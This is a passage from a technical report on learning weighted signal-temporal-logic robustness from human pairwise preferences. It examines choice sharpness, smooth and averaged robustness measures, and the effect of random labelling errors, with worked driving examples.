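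Contradictory answers also shift the sharper model's probabilities too much. If the driver says "A" and then "B" about the same pair, the probability of equal weights, the valuation with the smaller gap, ends at 0.70, compared with 0.503 at the original scale.

Suppose the driver has equal weights and a sharpness of 1, but the modeller assumes a sharpness of 10. The driver answers "B" 45% of the time, so there is a 20% chance of two "B" answers to two questions like this one, which would leave the modeller 98% sure of the wrong valuation. If the modeller assumes 0.1 instead, questions are wasted because each answer hardly moves the posterior, and it takes more than 180 consecutive "A" answers to reach 99%.

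The sharpness β also determines what the fit optimizes. When β is close to zero, log σ(βΔ) is roughly −log 2 + βΔ/2, so the most likely valuation is the one with the largest sum of gaps, counting misordered pairs as negative. When β is very large, correctly ordered pairs contribute almost nothing to the log-likelihood and each misordered pair lowers it by about β times the size of its gap, so the most likely valuation is the one with the smallest total of misordered gaps.

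Neither a very low nor a very high β makes the Bradley–Terry model equivalent to counting correctly ordered pairs. Suppose one valuation misorders a single pair by 2, and another misorders three pairs by 0.1 each. The first is better by the counting rule, but the second has the higher likelihood when β is very high. Raising β is therefore not a way to approximate the counting rule.

### Evidence on misjudged sharpness

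In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when a robot assumes the wrong β. They simulated people giving feedback about routes through a grid of coloured cells, where each colour had an unknown value. The feedback was demonstrations, pairwise comparisons or orders to stop. The robot either assumed β = 1, knew the true β, or estimated it from feedback about rewards it already knew.

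When the simulated people were very noisy, the estimated β performed much better than the default and about as well as the true value. Overestimating β hurt performance more than underestimating it, and Ghosal and colleagues recommend erring on the low side when no good estimate is available. One of their three arguments for the asymmetry is that a higher assumed β concentrates the posterior on fewer reward functions, so the robot becomes more confident whether or not the answers justify it. Another is that if the person makes a mistake, the likelihood of their true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises.

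Ghosal and colleagues' third argument is weaker. They claim that if the person never errs, the true reward is a maximum-likelihood estimate at any β, so guessing β too low does no harm. Their proof drops the denominator of the choice probability, which also depends on the reward. In the running example, a driver with equal weights gives the correct answer, "A", with probability 0.550 at β = 1. The wrong weights of 2/3 on distance and 1 on speed widen the gap to 0.47 and raise this probability to 0.615, so they have a higher likelihood than the true weights. A low guess is still safer than a high one, but it can distort the estimated reward.

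The evidence from real people is limited. Seven participants each gave five comparisons and five demonstrations for each of five known reward functions. The researchers estimated β from four of the functions and tested it on the fifth. Estimating β helped with demonstrations, which participants gave through deliberately slippery controls. It made little difference to comparisons because people answered them almost perfectly. Comparing two drives in a simulator is probably harder than comparing two paths on a grid, so this null result may not carry over to robustness scores.

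Fitting β also does not correct for every kind of human error. In simulations, it helped when the demonstrators were short-sighted or attended only to extreme moments, but not when they were too optimistic about outcomes. The bias toward extreme moments is relevant here because min-max robustness also scores a trajectory by its extreme moments.

### When the best-fitting sharpness is infinite

Suppose the weights have a fixed scale and we want to estimate β from the answers. Let Δᵢ be the lead of the preferred trajectory in pair i. The log-likelihood is

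−Σ log(1 + exp(−βΔᵢ)),

and its slope with respect to β is Σ Δᵢ · σ(−βΔᵢ). If every Δᵢ is positive, the slope is positive at every β. The likelihood keeps rising as β grows and never reaches a maximum, so the "best" estimate is infinite. Ghosal and colleagues likewise identify a person who never errs with β = ∞. Statisticians call data like this separable.

For a given set of weights, the estimate is finite and above zero only if two conditions hold. At least one answer must contradict the ranking, and the gaps for the answers that match the ranking must add up to more than the gaps for those that contradict it. If there are only three answers and all match the ranking, with gaps of 0.2, 0.5 and 1, the estimate is infinite. If a fourth answer contradicts the ranking on another pair with a gap of 0.2, the estimate drops to about 4.0. If that pair's gap is 1 instead, the estimate drops to about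 0.63. With so few answers, the estimate depends mostly on the gap of the one misordered pair.

Short questionnaires can easily produce separable data. Someone who errs on 10% of answers has a 28% chance of answering twelve questions without a mistake, and a formula with many weights can often reproduce the mistakes too. The percentages that Karagulle and colleagues report for their study with people imply that the returned valuation matched every training answer in 11 of 21 cases. In those 11 cases, fitting β along with the weights would have driven β to infinity. An infinite β would give zero probability to any later answer that contradicted the valuation.

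A prior on β keeps the estimate finite, but with separable data the prior largely determines the result. For the three matching answers above, the most likely β is about 3.1 under an exponential prior with a mean of 5 and about 5 under one with a mean of 10. Reporting the estimate without its prior would be misleading.

Repeating questions adds information. At β = 1, a person shown the same pair twice gives the same answer both times with probability 0.50 if the gap is 0.2, 0.61 if it is 1, and 0.96 if it is 4. If they contradict themselves, no valuation can fit both answers, so the fitted β stays finite. The 2024 article repeated its stop-sign questions, but the active method in the conference paper never repeats one. Karagulle and colleagues also mention that allowing repeats would let existing theory bound how far their greedy choice of questions falls short of the best strategy. Repetition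 doesn't reveal every error, though, since a viewer may remember the first answer or misjudge the clip in the same way twice.

### Estimating β for each person

Some questions give more information about β than others. If the two trajectories score the same, people choose at random whatever β is, and if the gap Δ between the scores is huge, they almost always choose the higher score. For known weights, the information in an answer is proportional to Δ²p(1 − p), where p is the probability of choosing the higher score. It is greatest when βΔ is about 2.4, where people choose the higher score about 92% of the time. Even with twelve questions at exactly this gap, a 95% interval for β would run from roughly 1/2.3 to 2.3 times the estimate. With twenty questions, the number Ghosal and colleagues used for each estimate in their user study, the factor would be about 1.9. The interval would be wider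 for a real questionnaire, because nobody knows the right gap or the weights in advance.

Ghosal and colleagues told people which reward to judge by, so the weights were known. A driving study could similarly ask participants to pick the car that leaves more room for the pedestrian, then fit β to their answers. This would measure how well people perceive distances, but it would not account for the fact that people may also be unsure what they want when deciding which ride they prefer.

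One can also learn β and the weights together. Ghosal and colleagues suggest averaging over the unknown reward, and the 2024 sampling method makes this easy. Once the weights have a common scale, each candidate pairs a valuation with a β, and Bayes' rule works as before. In the running example, pairing each of the two valuations with β = 1 and β = 10 gives four candidates, each with prior probability 1/4.

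| | Start | After "A" | After "A", then "B" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| β = 1 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.77 |

The contradiction now lowers the estimated sharpness and leaves the two valuations almost equally probable. With β fixed at 10, the same two answers give equal weights a probability of 0.70. Averaging over a few β values would take little computation and would also make the 99% stopping rule better calibrated. No published study of weighted robustness seems to have done this.

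The 2024 human study used u = 0.36 for every participant, so its model did not distinguish steady participants from erratic ones. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, says that such differences are commonly handled by giving each annotator a separate sharpness parameter. It calls this approach restrictive because each person's parameter stays the same in every context, and cites newer work in which sharpness varies with the type of context or the annotator's characteristics.

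When each person gives only a few answers, the usual remedy is partial pooling, which moves each person's estimate towards the group average, and moves it further when the estimate is less certain. *PEBS* (2026) applies this to the calibration of individual raters in language-model training, where people use the same 0–100 scale differently. Suppose log β has a standard deviation of 0.5 across drivers, and twelve well-chosen answers estimate each driver's log β with a standard error of 0.44. Pooling would then move each estimate about 44% of the way to the average. Participants with separable data have no finite estimate, so the model would have to fit everyone's answers at once.

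*Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) replaces the single number β with a function estimated jointly with the reward, which it describes as a challenge. The function can be zero or negative, to allow for teachers who tend to pick the worse response. A model based on robustness should rule out negative values, because a negative β would reverse every prediction. The model would then predict that people are more likely to prefer a trajectory that breaks the rules to one that obeys them.

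*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* also proposes varying the sharpness from one answer to the next. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), the robot assigns a separate sharpness to each feature in each question, based on what it predicts the person will notice. Setting a feature's sharpness to zero removes that feature from the choice probability.

Giving an ignored feature zero weight works when the utility is a weighted sum, but not when it is a minimum. If we multiply the speed margin by zero because the viewer ignored speed, the smaller of the two margins becomes zero for every car that obeys both rules, so speed determines all of those cars' scores and they tie. To drop a satisfied rule from an "and", we would have to remove it from the formula for that question or give it a very large weight.

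## Exact, smooth and averaged robustness

The choice sharpness β multiplies the robustness gap, but the size and sign of that gap depend on how a formula combines margins from different rules and moments. Min-max robustness keeps only the smallest or largest value at each operator. Researchers in control and robot learning have proposed many alternatives, mostly to make optimisation easier. In a choice model, each alternative is also an assumption about what a person notices when watching a trajectory.

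### Ties under the exact minimum

Exact min-max robustness equals one margin at one moment. If two trajectories share that margin, the Bradley–Terry model gives each a 50% chance of being preferred, whatever happens in the rest of the clip. *Ro-To-Go! Robust Reactive Control with Signal Temporal Logic* (Ilyes, Brudermüller and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that starts between two obstacles and then has to get past a person. The tight start limits the robustness of every route to 0.1. Two routes have the same robustness even though one comes within 0.13 m of the person and the other stays 0.79 m away. Someone comparing them would be unlikely to choose at random.

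Halder and colleagues found similar ties when they compared eleven robustness measures in 2026. They drew 21 trajectories for a car passing a broken-down vehicle. At the second of two planning times, the eleven trajectories that turn back towards the lane all had the same value of exact robustness for the lane-keeping rule.

Learned weights break such a tie only if they make a different predicate or moment critical for at least one trajectory. Gradient methods have trouble finding those weights, because the score depends locally only on the weights along the path to the critical predicate. Suppose the formula "always (distance rule and speed rule)" covers 50 time steps, with one weight per step and one per rule. A single comparison then gives a nonzero gradient for at most four of the 52 weights, two for each trajectory.

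### The log-sum-exp minimum

A common smooth replacement for the minimum of m values a₁, …, a_m is

−(1/k) · log(exp(−k a₁) + … + exp(−k a_m)).

The smoothing sharpness k controls how closely the smooth minimum follows the exact minimum. Many papers call it β, but this report uses β for choice sharpness. The largest term in the sum is exp(−k · min), and the whole sum is at most m times that term, so the smooth minimum lies between min − log(m)/k and min. The smooth maximum, (1/k) · log(exp(k a₁) + … + exp(k a_m)), lies between max and max + log(m)/k. In a nested formula the errors can add up. For example, an "always" over 50 steps around an "and" of two rules can be off by up to (log 50 + log 2)/k, or about 4.6/k.

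Consider two new trajectories, C and D, which both keep more than 2 m from a pedestrian. (This C is not the rule-breaking car from the earlier examples.) Their distance margins over five time steps are

C: 0.5, 2, 2, 2, 2

D: 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6

C has a fairly small margin for a moment and a large one otherwise, while D's margin stays fairly small throughout. With all weights and β equal to 1, the exact minimum gives scores of 0.5 for C and 0.6 for D, so the predicted probability that people choose C is σ(−0.1) = 0.475. Log-sum-exp with k = 1 gives scores of −0.14 and −1.01, which raises the probability to 0.705. At k = 10 the probability is 0.515, and D becomes the more likely choice only when k exceeds about 16.

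At k = 10, the smooth minimum ranks C above D because it depends on how many margins are low as well as on the lowest one. D's five equal margins of 0.6 lower its score by log(5)/k, which is 0.16 at k = 10, to 0.44. C has only one low margin, so its score stays almost exactly 0.5. Since D's true minimum is 0.1 higher than C's, D scores higher only when k exceeds log(5)/0.1, or about 16.

Dividing the sum by m before taking the logarithm doesn't remove the count bias. It corrects D's score to 0.6, but it also raises C's score by the same log(5)/k, so the gap between them stays the same. Whether the bias is a fault depends on the viewer. Someone who thinks it is worse for a car to stay close for five seconds than to come close briefly does count low margins, but nothing suggests they do so at the rate implied by a k chosen for numerical convenience.

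The bias is harder to defend when the rules being compared have windows of different lengths. At k = 10, a rule that holds by 0.7 at each of 50 steps scores 0.7 − log(50)/10 = 0.31, while a rule that holds by 0.5 at each of 5 steps scores 0.34. The first rule scores lower only because it covers more steps.

### What smoothing does to the safety guarantee

The guarantee that no violating trajectory outranks a satisfying one no longer holds at k = 1. Both C and D have negative scores although they obey the rule. A car that breaks the rule by 0.1 m for one step and then keeps a margin of 5 m for four steps has a log-sum-exp score of −0.12, which is higher than both. The model predicts that people choose this car over D 71% of the time.

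Pant, Abbas and Mangharam used this kind of smoothing for robot control in 2017. Their method bounds the error by some δ, so it must require a smooth score of at least δ to be sure that a trajectory satisfies the formula, according to *Arithmetic-Geometric Mean Robustness for Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta, 2019). In that paper's robot examples, run at k = 10, the smooth and exact scores differed by 0.04 to 0.21. A preference learner could check the sign of the exact score separately and rank all satisfying trajectories above all violating ones, but the utility would then no longer be a single smooth score.

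Gilpin, Kurtz and Lin later used a different smooth maximum, the softmax-weighted mean

(a₁ exp(k a₁) + … + a_m exp(k a_m)) / (exp(k a₁) + … + exp(k a_m)).

This is a weighted average in which larger values count for more, so it never exceeds the true maximum. Combined with the log-sum-exp minimum, it gives a score that never overestimates exact robustness, as long as negations appear only directly in front of predicates. A positive score then guarantees satisfaction, but a satisfying trajectory can still score below zero, as D does at k = 1. This guarantee is enough for a planner that only needs to avoid violations, but a preference model also needs satisfying trajectories to have positive scores, since one with a negative score can rank below a violating trajectory.

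The same kind of weighted mean, with the signs in its exponents reversed, can approximate the minimum without the count bias. Five equal margins of 0.6 average to 0.6, and C and D are in the same order as under exact robustness once k exceeds about 2.7. But the weighted mean is never below the true minimum, so it can be positive even when one step violates the rule.

It can also give a lower score when a car leaves more room. At k = 1, C scores 1.21, but if the car keeps 3 m to spare instead of 2 m on the four good steps, its score drops to 1.12. The larger margins are worth more, but they get so much less weight that the single low margin dominates the average. This behavior is hard to justify in a utility, and the log-sum-exp minimum does not have this problem.

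### Averaging over time

Averaged robustness depends on the whole clip. Akazaki and Hasuo proposed a version for falsification in 2015, and Lindemann and Dimarogonas developed one for sampled signals in *Robust Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications using Average Space Robustness* (2016). Mehdipour and colleagues note that these methods average only over time and keep the exact minimum and maximum for "and" and "or". Using them to model a viewer assumes that the viewer watches the whole clip but judges each moment by the rule it comes closest to breaking.

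The plain average of the margins is 1.7 for C and 0.6 for D, so the predicted probability of choosing C is 0.750. C keeps the higher average however the designer scales the margins, because multiplying every margin by the same factor multiplies both averages by that factor.

But a plain average isn't sound. If a car comes 1 m too close for one step and has 2 m to spare for the other four, its average margin is 1.4 m. The model would give that car a 69% chance of being chosen over D, which breaks no rule. To keep the safety guarantee, an averaged score has to treat satisfied and violated formulas differently.

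### The arithmetic-geometric mean

Mehdipour and colleagues' 2019 measure, AGM robustness, does this by switching formulas according to whether anything is violated. For an "and" or an "always" with m inputs, the score is

- the m-th root of (1 + a₁)(1 + a₂)…(1 + a_m), minus 1, if every input is positive;
- the sum of the negative inputs divided by m, otherwise.

"Or" and "eventually" work the same way with the signs reversed. Mehdipour and colleagues prove that the AGM score always has the same sign as exact robustness, and that raising an input never lowers the score. In one of their examples, a signal must always stay above 0.5. Two signals have the same exact robustness of 0.1, but their AGM scores are 0.41 and 0.1 because the first comes near the threshold much less often.

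They describe the "eventually" score as rewarding a signal for satisfying the condition as early and for as long as possible. The formula rewards only duration, because reordering a signal's values doesn't change its score. Order doesn't affect any of the other unweighted aggregations discussed here either. If a driver cares more about the end of a manoeuvre than the beginning, the time-step weights have to reflect that.

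AGM robustness was designed for signals normalised to run from −1 to 1. Halder and colleagues apply the formula to raw margins, which gives C a score of 1.61 and D a score of 0.6, so the probability of choosing C is 0.733. The formula adds 1 to each input, so doubling all the margins doesn't exactly double the score. C's score rises to 3.16 instead of 3.22. The difference is small here, but it means the size of the weights affects more than the sharpness of the choices.

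The switch between formulas also creates a jump at the boundary between obeying and breaking a rule. Suppose a car has a margin of 2 m on four steps and just above zero on the fifth. Its AGM score is about 1.41. If it comes a millimetre closer and just breaks the rule, its score drops to roughly zero. The model would therefore predict that people choose the legal pass over the illegal one 80% of the time, although no viewer could tell them apart. Under exact min-max, the probability is almost one half. The jump gives the safety guarantee more effect on the choice probabilities, but this relies on the assumption that people perceive a legal threshold precisely.

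### Generalised means

Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta (2025), in *Generalized Mean Robustness for Signal Temporal Logic*, introduce a family of robustness functions with adjustable parameters, based on the power mean. The power mean of m positive numbers with exponent p is

((a₁^p + … + a_m^p)/m)^(1/p).

The power mean is the ordinary average at p = 1. It approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0 and the minimum as p goes to minus infinity, so a lower p gives more weight to the lowest values. For C and D, p = −1 gives scores of 1.25 and 0.6 and a probability of 0.657. Their order matches the one under exact robustness again when p falls below about −8.8.

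Halder and colleagues use a version with a different formula for a violated "and" or "always". It takes a power mean of the sizes of the violations, counting satisfied inputs as zero, and negates the result so that the score keeps the right sign. Multiplying all the inputs by a positive number multiplies the score by that number, because the exponent p has no units. The smoothing sharpness k is measured in inverse units of the margin, so if distances are converted from metres to centimetres, a k of 10 has to become 0.1 to have the same effect, while p stays the same.

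Halder and colleagues set the exponent to 2 for both satisfied and violated formulas. For satisfied ones, the resulting "minimum" is above the ordinary average, at 1.80 for C. Their planner isn't affected because it penalises only negative scores, but the setting would be a poor choice for comparing legal trajectories. With any positive exponent, the score also jumps at the boundary, as AGM does. Zero and negative exponents avoid the jump, since the mean then approaches zero when any one margin does.

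They object to averaged measures mainly because of how these measures combine rules. If one rule in an "and" is violated by 100 and the other is satisfied by 0.1, a power mean with an exponent of 1 gives −50, which halves the violation because a second rule exists. Splitting a rule into several equivalent parts could also change the score this way. Their alternative keeps the exact minimum across rules and, within each predicate, combines the size of a margin with its duration. In their test with 21 trajectories, this measure and the power mean both separated the trajectories that tied under exact robustness. The smooth measure based on log-sum-exp gave nine of them almost the same score.

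### A limit on how smooth a sound score can be

*On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks* (Varnai and Dimarogonas, 2020) discusses what properties a score should have if a robot is to learn from it. One property, called shadow-lifting, is that raising any one input to an "and" should raise the result when all the inputs are equal. The exact minimum lacks this property because it stays at the value of the other inputs.

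They also prove that an "and" can't be sound, smooth everywhere and idempotent at once, where idempotent means that if all inputs equal a, so does the result. If one of two inputs is zero and the other is positive, a sound, continuous score must be zero, because it changes sign when the first input does. This holds however small the positive input is, so the score's slope with respect to that input is zero at the origin. By symmetry, the slope with respect to the other input is also zero. If the score were smooth, raising both inputs from zero to a tiny ε would then leave it unchanged to first order, but idempotence requires it to rise by ε.

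Every method therefore lacks soundness, idempotence or smoothness. Log-sum-exp is smooth but neither sound nor idempotent, while AGM is sound and idempotent but discontinuous. *Optimization with Temporal and Logical Specifications via Generalized Mean-based Smooth Robustness Measures* (2024) proposes a sound, continuously differentiable measure, which by this theorem cannot be idempotent. A trajectory with a constant margin of 0.6 would then get a score other than 0.6. This matters little for optimisation, but differences between scores become harder to interpret in metres.

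Varnai and Dimarogonas's own measure is smooth except where two or more inputs tie for the minimum. For positive inputs, it is a weighted mean in which each weight depends on the ratio of that input to the smallest one, so it is sound and scales with the margins. With its sharpness parameter set to 1, C scores 0.75 and the probability of choosing C is 0.537. Like the other weighted mean, though, it can fall when margins improve. Raising C's four good margins from 2 to 3 lowers C's score to 0.57.

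| Aggregation | Score of C | Score of D | P(C over D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact minimum | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.475 |
| Log-sum-exp, k = 1 | −0.14 | −1.01 | 0.705 |
| Log-sum-exp, k = 10 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.515 |
| Weighted-mean minimum, k = 1 | 1.21 | 0.60 | 0.647 |
| Plain average | 1.70 | 0.60 | 0.750 |
| AGM | 1.61 | 0.60 | 0.733 |
| Varnai–Dimarogonas, sharpness 1 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.537 |
| Power mean, p = −1 | 1.25 | 0.60 | 0.657 |

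These figures follow from the published definitions with β = 1. They differ partly because the gaps differ in size, which a different β could offset. No positive β can make the exact minimum agree with the others, because at these settings D scores higher only under the exact minimum.

### Longer clips

A longer time window can change the smooth and averaged scores even when exact robustness stays the same. Suppose both cars drive on for five more steps with 2 m to spare. Exact robustness doesn't change, so the probability of choosing C stays at 0.475. The gap between the plain averages halves from 1.1 to 0.55, so the probability falls from 0.750 to 0.634. With log-sum-exp at k = 1, it falls from 0.705 to 0.652.

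If β stays fixed, averaging therefore makes the model predict noisier choices for longer clips. This may be right if uneventful driving at the end distracts viewers from the earlier difference. If viewers ignore the uneventful part, the modeller would have to raise β or shorten the window to the part where the trajectories differ. Averaging also shrinks the penalty for a brief violation as the window gets longer. Under AGM, one step that breaks a rule by 1 m scores −0.2 over five steps and −0.02 over fifty.

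If sampling the same clip twice as often only repeats each value, the averages and the exact minimum stay the same, while log-sum-exp lowers both "always" scores by log(2)/k. The gap between them doesn't change, but the shift would affect a formula that combines an "always" with a condition at a single moment.

| Aggregation | Sign matches satisfaction? | Doubling the outermost weights doubles the score? | Effect of a longer window |
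|---|---|---|---|
| Exact min-max | yes | yes | none without a new extreme |
| Log-sum-exp for minimum and maximum | no | no, at fixed k | more low margins lower "always" |
| Log-sum-exp minimum, weighted-mean maximum | only a positive score is conclusive | no, at fixed k | more low margins lower "always" |
| Plain average over time | no | yes | each step counts for less |
| AGM | yes | not in general | each step counts for less |
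| Varnai–Dimarogonas | yes | yes | each step counts for less |
| Generalised mean | yes | yes | each step counts for less |

The table excludes scores of exactly zero and assumes that each weight multiplies its input, as in weighted robustness. Mehdipour and colleagues showed in their weighted STL paper that other recursive scores can also be weighted, in different ways. If the weights instead set each input's share of an average, doubling all of them doesn't change the score.

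A similar table in *Study of Signal Temporal Logic Robustness Metrics for Robotic Tasks Optimization* (Dhonthi, Schillinger and colleagues, 2021) lists log-sum-exp as scale-invariant and lacking shadow-lifting. At a fixed k, the formula is not scale-invariant and does have shadow-lifting. Doubling D's margins at k = 1 changes its score from −1.01 to −0.41, whereas scale invariance would require −2.02. When m inputs are equal, raising one of them by a small amount raises the score by 1/m of that amount.

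### Scaling the weights also changes the smoothing

Under exact min-max, scaling the outermost weights has the same effect as scaling β. Under log-sum-exp, it also makes the minimum sharper. If LSE_k stands for the log-sum-exp minimum at smoothing sharpness k, then for any positive c

LSE_k(c·a₁, …, c·a_m) = c · LSE_ck(a₁, …, a_m).

To check this, write 1/k as c/(ck) in the definition. Scaling the weights by 10 at k = 1 therefore gives the gap that k = 10 would give, multiplied by 10. For C and D, the consequences are surprisingly large:

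| Weights multiplied by | P(C over D), exact minimum | P(C over D), log-sum-exp, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.475 | 0.705 |
| 3 | 0.426 | 0.780 |
| 10 | 0.269 | 0.648 |
| 20 | 0.119 | 0.404 |

As the weights grow, the choice of D becomes steadily more certain with the exact minimum, but with log-sum-exp the predicted preference for C first strengthens, then weakens, and finally reverses. A learner that increases the weights to fit consistent answers may therefore change the predicted ranking instead of making it more certain.

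Several results about weighted robustness depend on exact scaling and fail under smoothing. Capping all weights at 1 no longer preserves every ranking. With equal time weights and k = 10, for example, no valuation under the cap ranks D above C, because the effective smoothing sharpness never exceeds 10. The 2024 conference paper's procedure, which increases the outermost weights until the smallest gap reaches a chosen size, could also reorder trajectories. Moving a factor from an inner operator to an outer one leaves exact scores unchanged but changes how strongly the inner operator smooths.

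The same property could help separate β from the scale of the weights, which is impossible with exact min-max, however much data there is. With log-sum-exp at a fixed k, the scale also determines how much duration matters, so β and the scale affect the answers differently. Estimating them this way would be fragile in practice because it relies on k having the right value. If k is also unknown, β and the scale again can't be separated, because multiplying the weights by c and dividing both β and k by c leaves every choice probability unchanged.

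The simplest way to avoid the interaction is to use a score that scales exactly, such as a generalised mean. If log-sum-exp is needed for its smoothness, the modeller can first fix the scale of the weights, for example by setting the largest weight under every operator to 1, and then fit β and k separately. The fitted k would then measure how much a long spell of low margins matters to the viewer compared with a short one.

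### Gradient search in the 2024 article

In their 2024 article, Karagulle and colleagues set the softness coefficient of the smooth minimum and maximum (k here) to 10¹⁰ for the gradient search. Smoothing then has practically no effect, since the error bound log(m)/k is about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ even for a thousand margins. A step whose margin is a micrometre above the minimum has exp(−10,000) times the influence of the critical step, and a computer rounds that factor to zero. The gradient therefore reaches the same few weights as under the exact minimum.

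This setting protected the safety guarantee but gave up the main benefit of smoothing. The article's learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and its steep surrogate for the number of correctly ordered pairs also slowed the search. The search ordered 72.4% of the stop-sign test pairs correctly, compared with 77.0% for random sampling, and was too slow to use on the pedestrian formula.

One remedy they investigated is a lower softness coefficient, which they warn might compromise soundness. Moderate smoothing does spread out the gradient. At k = 1, C's lowest step receives 53% of the gradient and each of the others 12%, whereas at k = 10 the lowest step receives more than 99.999%. But k = 1 is also the setting at which both C and D get negative scores.

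In their conclusion, they suggest studying whether other smooth robustness metrics help with convergence. AGM and generalised means look like natural candidates because they spread the gradient without losing the sign guarantee. They wouldn't remove every flat region. When an "and" is violated, its satisfied parts don't affect either score, so the weights of those parts get no gradient. Mehdipour and colleagues claim in their 2019 paper that AGM's gradient is nonzero wherever the score is smooth, but their formula for a violated "and" contradicts this.

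Results from robotics don't show that smoothing reliably helps either. Dhonthi and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to visit three regions within set time windows. With Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier results to choose the next settings to try, the arm met all the constraints in 12.7% of attempts using exact robustness, 10.0% using log-sum-exp and 29.9% using Gilpin and colleagues' combination. With a second optimiser, no measure exceeded 7%. They add that both smooth measures need their sharpness tuned to each problem.

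Nobody seems to have followed up the 2024 suggestion for weighted preference learning. The group's later methods don't use gradients. Sampling weight valuations works equally well with any of these scores, so it gives no computational reason to prefer a smooth one. The exact solver in the 2025 paper depends on the exact minimum and maximum, because taking logarithms turns products of weights into sums but does not simplify an average of several products.

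### Which score matches human choices

As of October 2026, no published study seems to have tested which aggregation best predicts people's choices between trajectories. Existing comparisons evaluate planning and control instead. Halder and colleagues tested whether a planner could tell manoeuvres apart and how long it took to compute them. Mehdipour and colleagues added noise to a robot's controls and found that a plan optimised for AGM broke its requirement in 41% of simulations, compared with 58% for log-sum-exp. A score that produces plans able to withstand noise may not predict which trajectories passengers prefer.

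Pairs such as C and D would make a useful test because the exact minimum and the average predict opposite choices. If the weights and β were known and the average's probability of 0.750 were the true one, about 30 answers to such pairs would typically favour it over the exact minimum's 0.475 by 99 to 1. Distinguishing exact robustness from log-sum-exp at k = 10 would take more than a thousand answers, because they predict probabilities of 0.475 and 0.515.

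But the weights are unknown, and unequal time weights can give the same ranking as averaging on a single pair. If the first step has a weight of 1 and the others 0.5, exact weighted robustness gives C a score of 0.5 and D a score of 0.3. A preference for C therefore doesn't rule out the exact minimum.

A stronger test compares D with five versions of C, each with its low margin of 0.5 at a different one of the five steps. Under the exact minimum, D's score is 0.6 times the smallest time weight. The version of C that dips at the step with that weight scores 0.5 times the same weight, so D beats at least one of the five versions, whatever the weights are. Under a weighted average, a version of C loses to D only if its low step carries more than about 93% of the total weight, and at most one step can carry that much.

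A person who consistently prefers all five versions of C to D therefore cannot be following the exact minimum of this formula, and a person who prefers D to two or more of them cannot be averaging. Researchers would need to repeat the pairs to tell a consistent preference from a slip, but showing five pairs six times each would require 30 answers, no more than many participants in the existing studies have given.

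## What random labelling errors do to the learned weights

A viewer who picks D over one version of C may prefer D or may have pressed the wrong button. The Bradley–Terry model predicts errors mainly on pairs with nearly equal scores, but a wrong button press, swapped video labels or a misread instruction can spoil an easy comparison as readily as a hard one.

### A flip rate on top of the choice model

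Suppose a person forms an intended answer according to the Bradley–Terry model with sharpness β. With probability η, the recorded answer is then the opposite one, whatever the pair. The record can show "A" in two ways: the person meant "A" and no flip occurred, or the person meant "B" and a flip did. With Δ for A's lead over B,

P(recorded "A") = (1 − η) · σ(βΔ) + η · (1 − σ(βΔ)) = η + (1 − 2η) · σ(βΔ).

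At η = 0.1, this probability runs from 0.1 to 0.9 instead of from 0 to 1, so one answer in ten is wrong even when the gap is enormous. (As β grows, the formula turns into the constant-error model that justifies counting.)

The same problem arises in surveys. Hausman, Abrevaya and Scott-Morton (1998), in *Misclassification of the dependent variable in a discrete-response setting*, studied misclassified yes-or-no answers, with one error rate for true "no" answers and another for true "yes" answers. If neither rate depends on the respondent's characteristics and the two rates sum to less than one, each characteristic's effect on the observed probability is multiplied by one minus that sum. Setting both rates to η gives the factor 1 − 2η above and the condition that η is below one half. *Misclassification of current status data* derives the equivalent formula for imperfect medical tests and notes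 that the observed result still follows a standard regression model with a modified link function.

### What an ordinary fit recovers

Suppose an analyst ignores the flips and fits σ(bΔ) to a large number of answers, all at one gap Δ. The fitted b settles where σ(bΔ) equals the recorded frequency. With a true β of 1 and η = 0.1, the definitions give these values:

| Gap Δ | Intended choices of the higher score | Recorded choices of the higher score | Fitted sharpness b |
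|---|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 50% | 50% | 0.80 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 68.5% | 0.78 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 80.5% | 0.71 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 88.6% | 0.51 |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 90.0% | 0.22 |

When the gap Δ is small, random labelling errors at rate η shrink b by the factor 1 − 2η. When Δ is large and η = 0.1, the recorded frequency can't exceed 90%, which corresponds to a logistic input of about 2.2, so b falls roughly as 2.2/Δ.

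A real questionnaire includes pairs with different gaps, but the model has a single b for all of them. If half the answers are at a gap of 1 and half at a gap of 4, the best value of b is about 0.55, which is close to the value for the wide gap because those pairs constrain b more. The fitted model then predicts that people choose the higher-scoring option 63% of the time at a gap of 1, well below both the recorded 68.5% and the intended 73.1%.

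If all the weights shrank by the same factor, the ranking would not change. But different weights can be learned from different pairs. Suppose a driver's true weights are 1 on distance and 0.6 on speed, so that B scores 0.8, A scores 0.6 and the driver prefers B. The questionnaire has two kinds of pair. In one, two slow cars pass the pedestrian at distances that differ by 4 m, and distance is critical for both. In the other, two cars stay far from the pedestrian while their top speeds differ by 1 m/s, and speed is critical for both. The true score gaps are 4 and 0.6.

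With β fixed at 1 and one answer in ten flipped, the ordinary fit gives a distance weight of 0.51 and a speed weight of 0.47. This raises the ratio of speed weight to distance weight from 0.6 to 0.93. Above 0.8, the learned formula ranks A over B, which is the wrong order. More answers of the same kind wouldn't correct this, because the wrong weights reproduce the recorded frequencies exactly. Choosing the weights that order the most pairs correctly would avoid the mistake, but these pairs couldn't narrow down the weights, since any positive weights order them correctly.

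Random errors don't always distort the weights this much. In *Misclassification in Binary Choice Models*, Meyer and Mittag (2014) used survey data on food stamps matched to administrative records, and added simulated random misreporting to the true answers. In one dataset, the simulation changed 2.4% of the true "no" answers and 26% of the true "yes" answers. The probit coefficients for poverty and age shrank by 20.5% and 22.2%, so their ratio hardly changed. In a second dataset with more misreporting, all three coefficients shrank by 32% to 33%.

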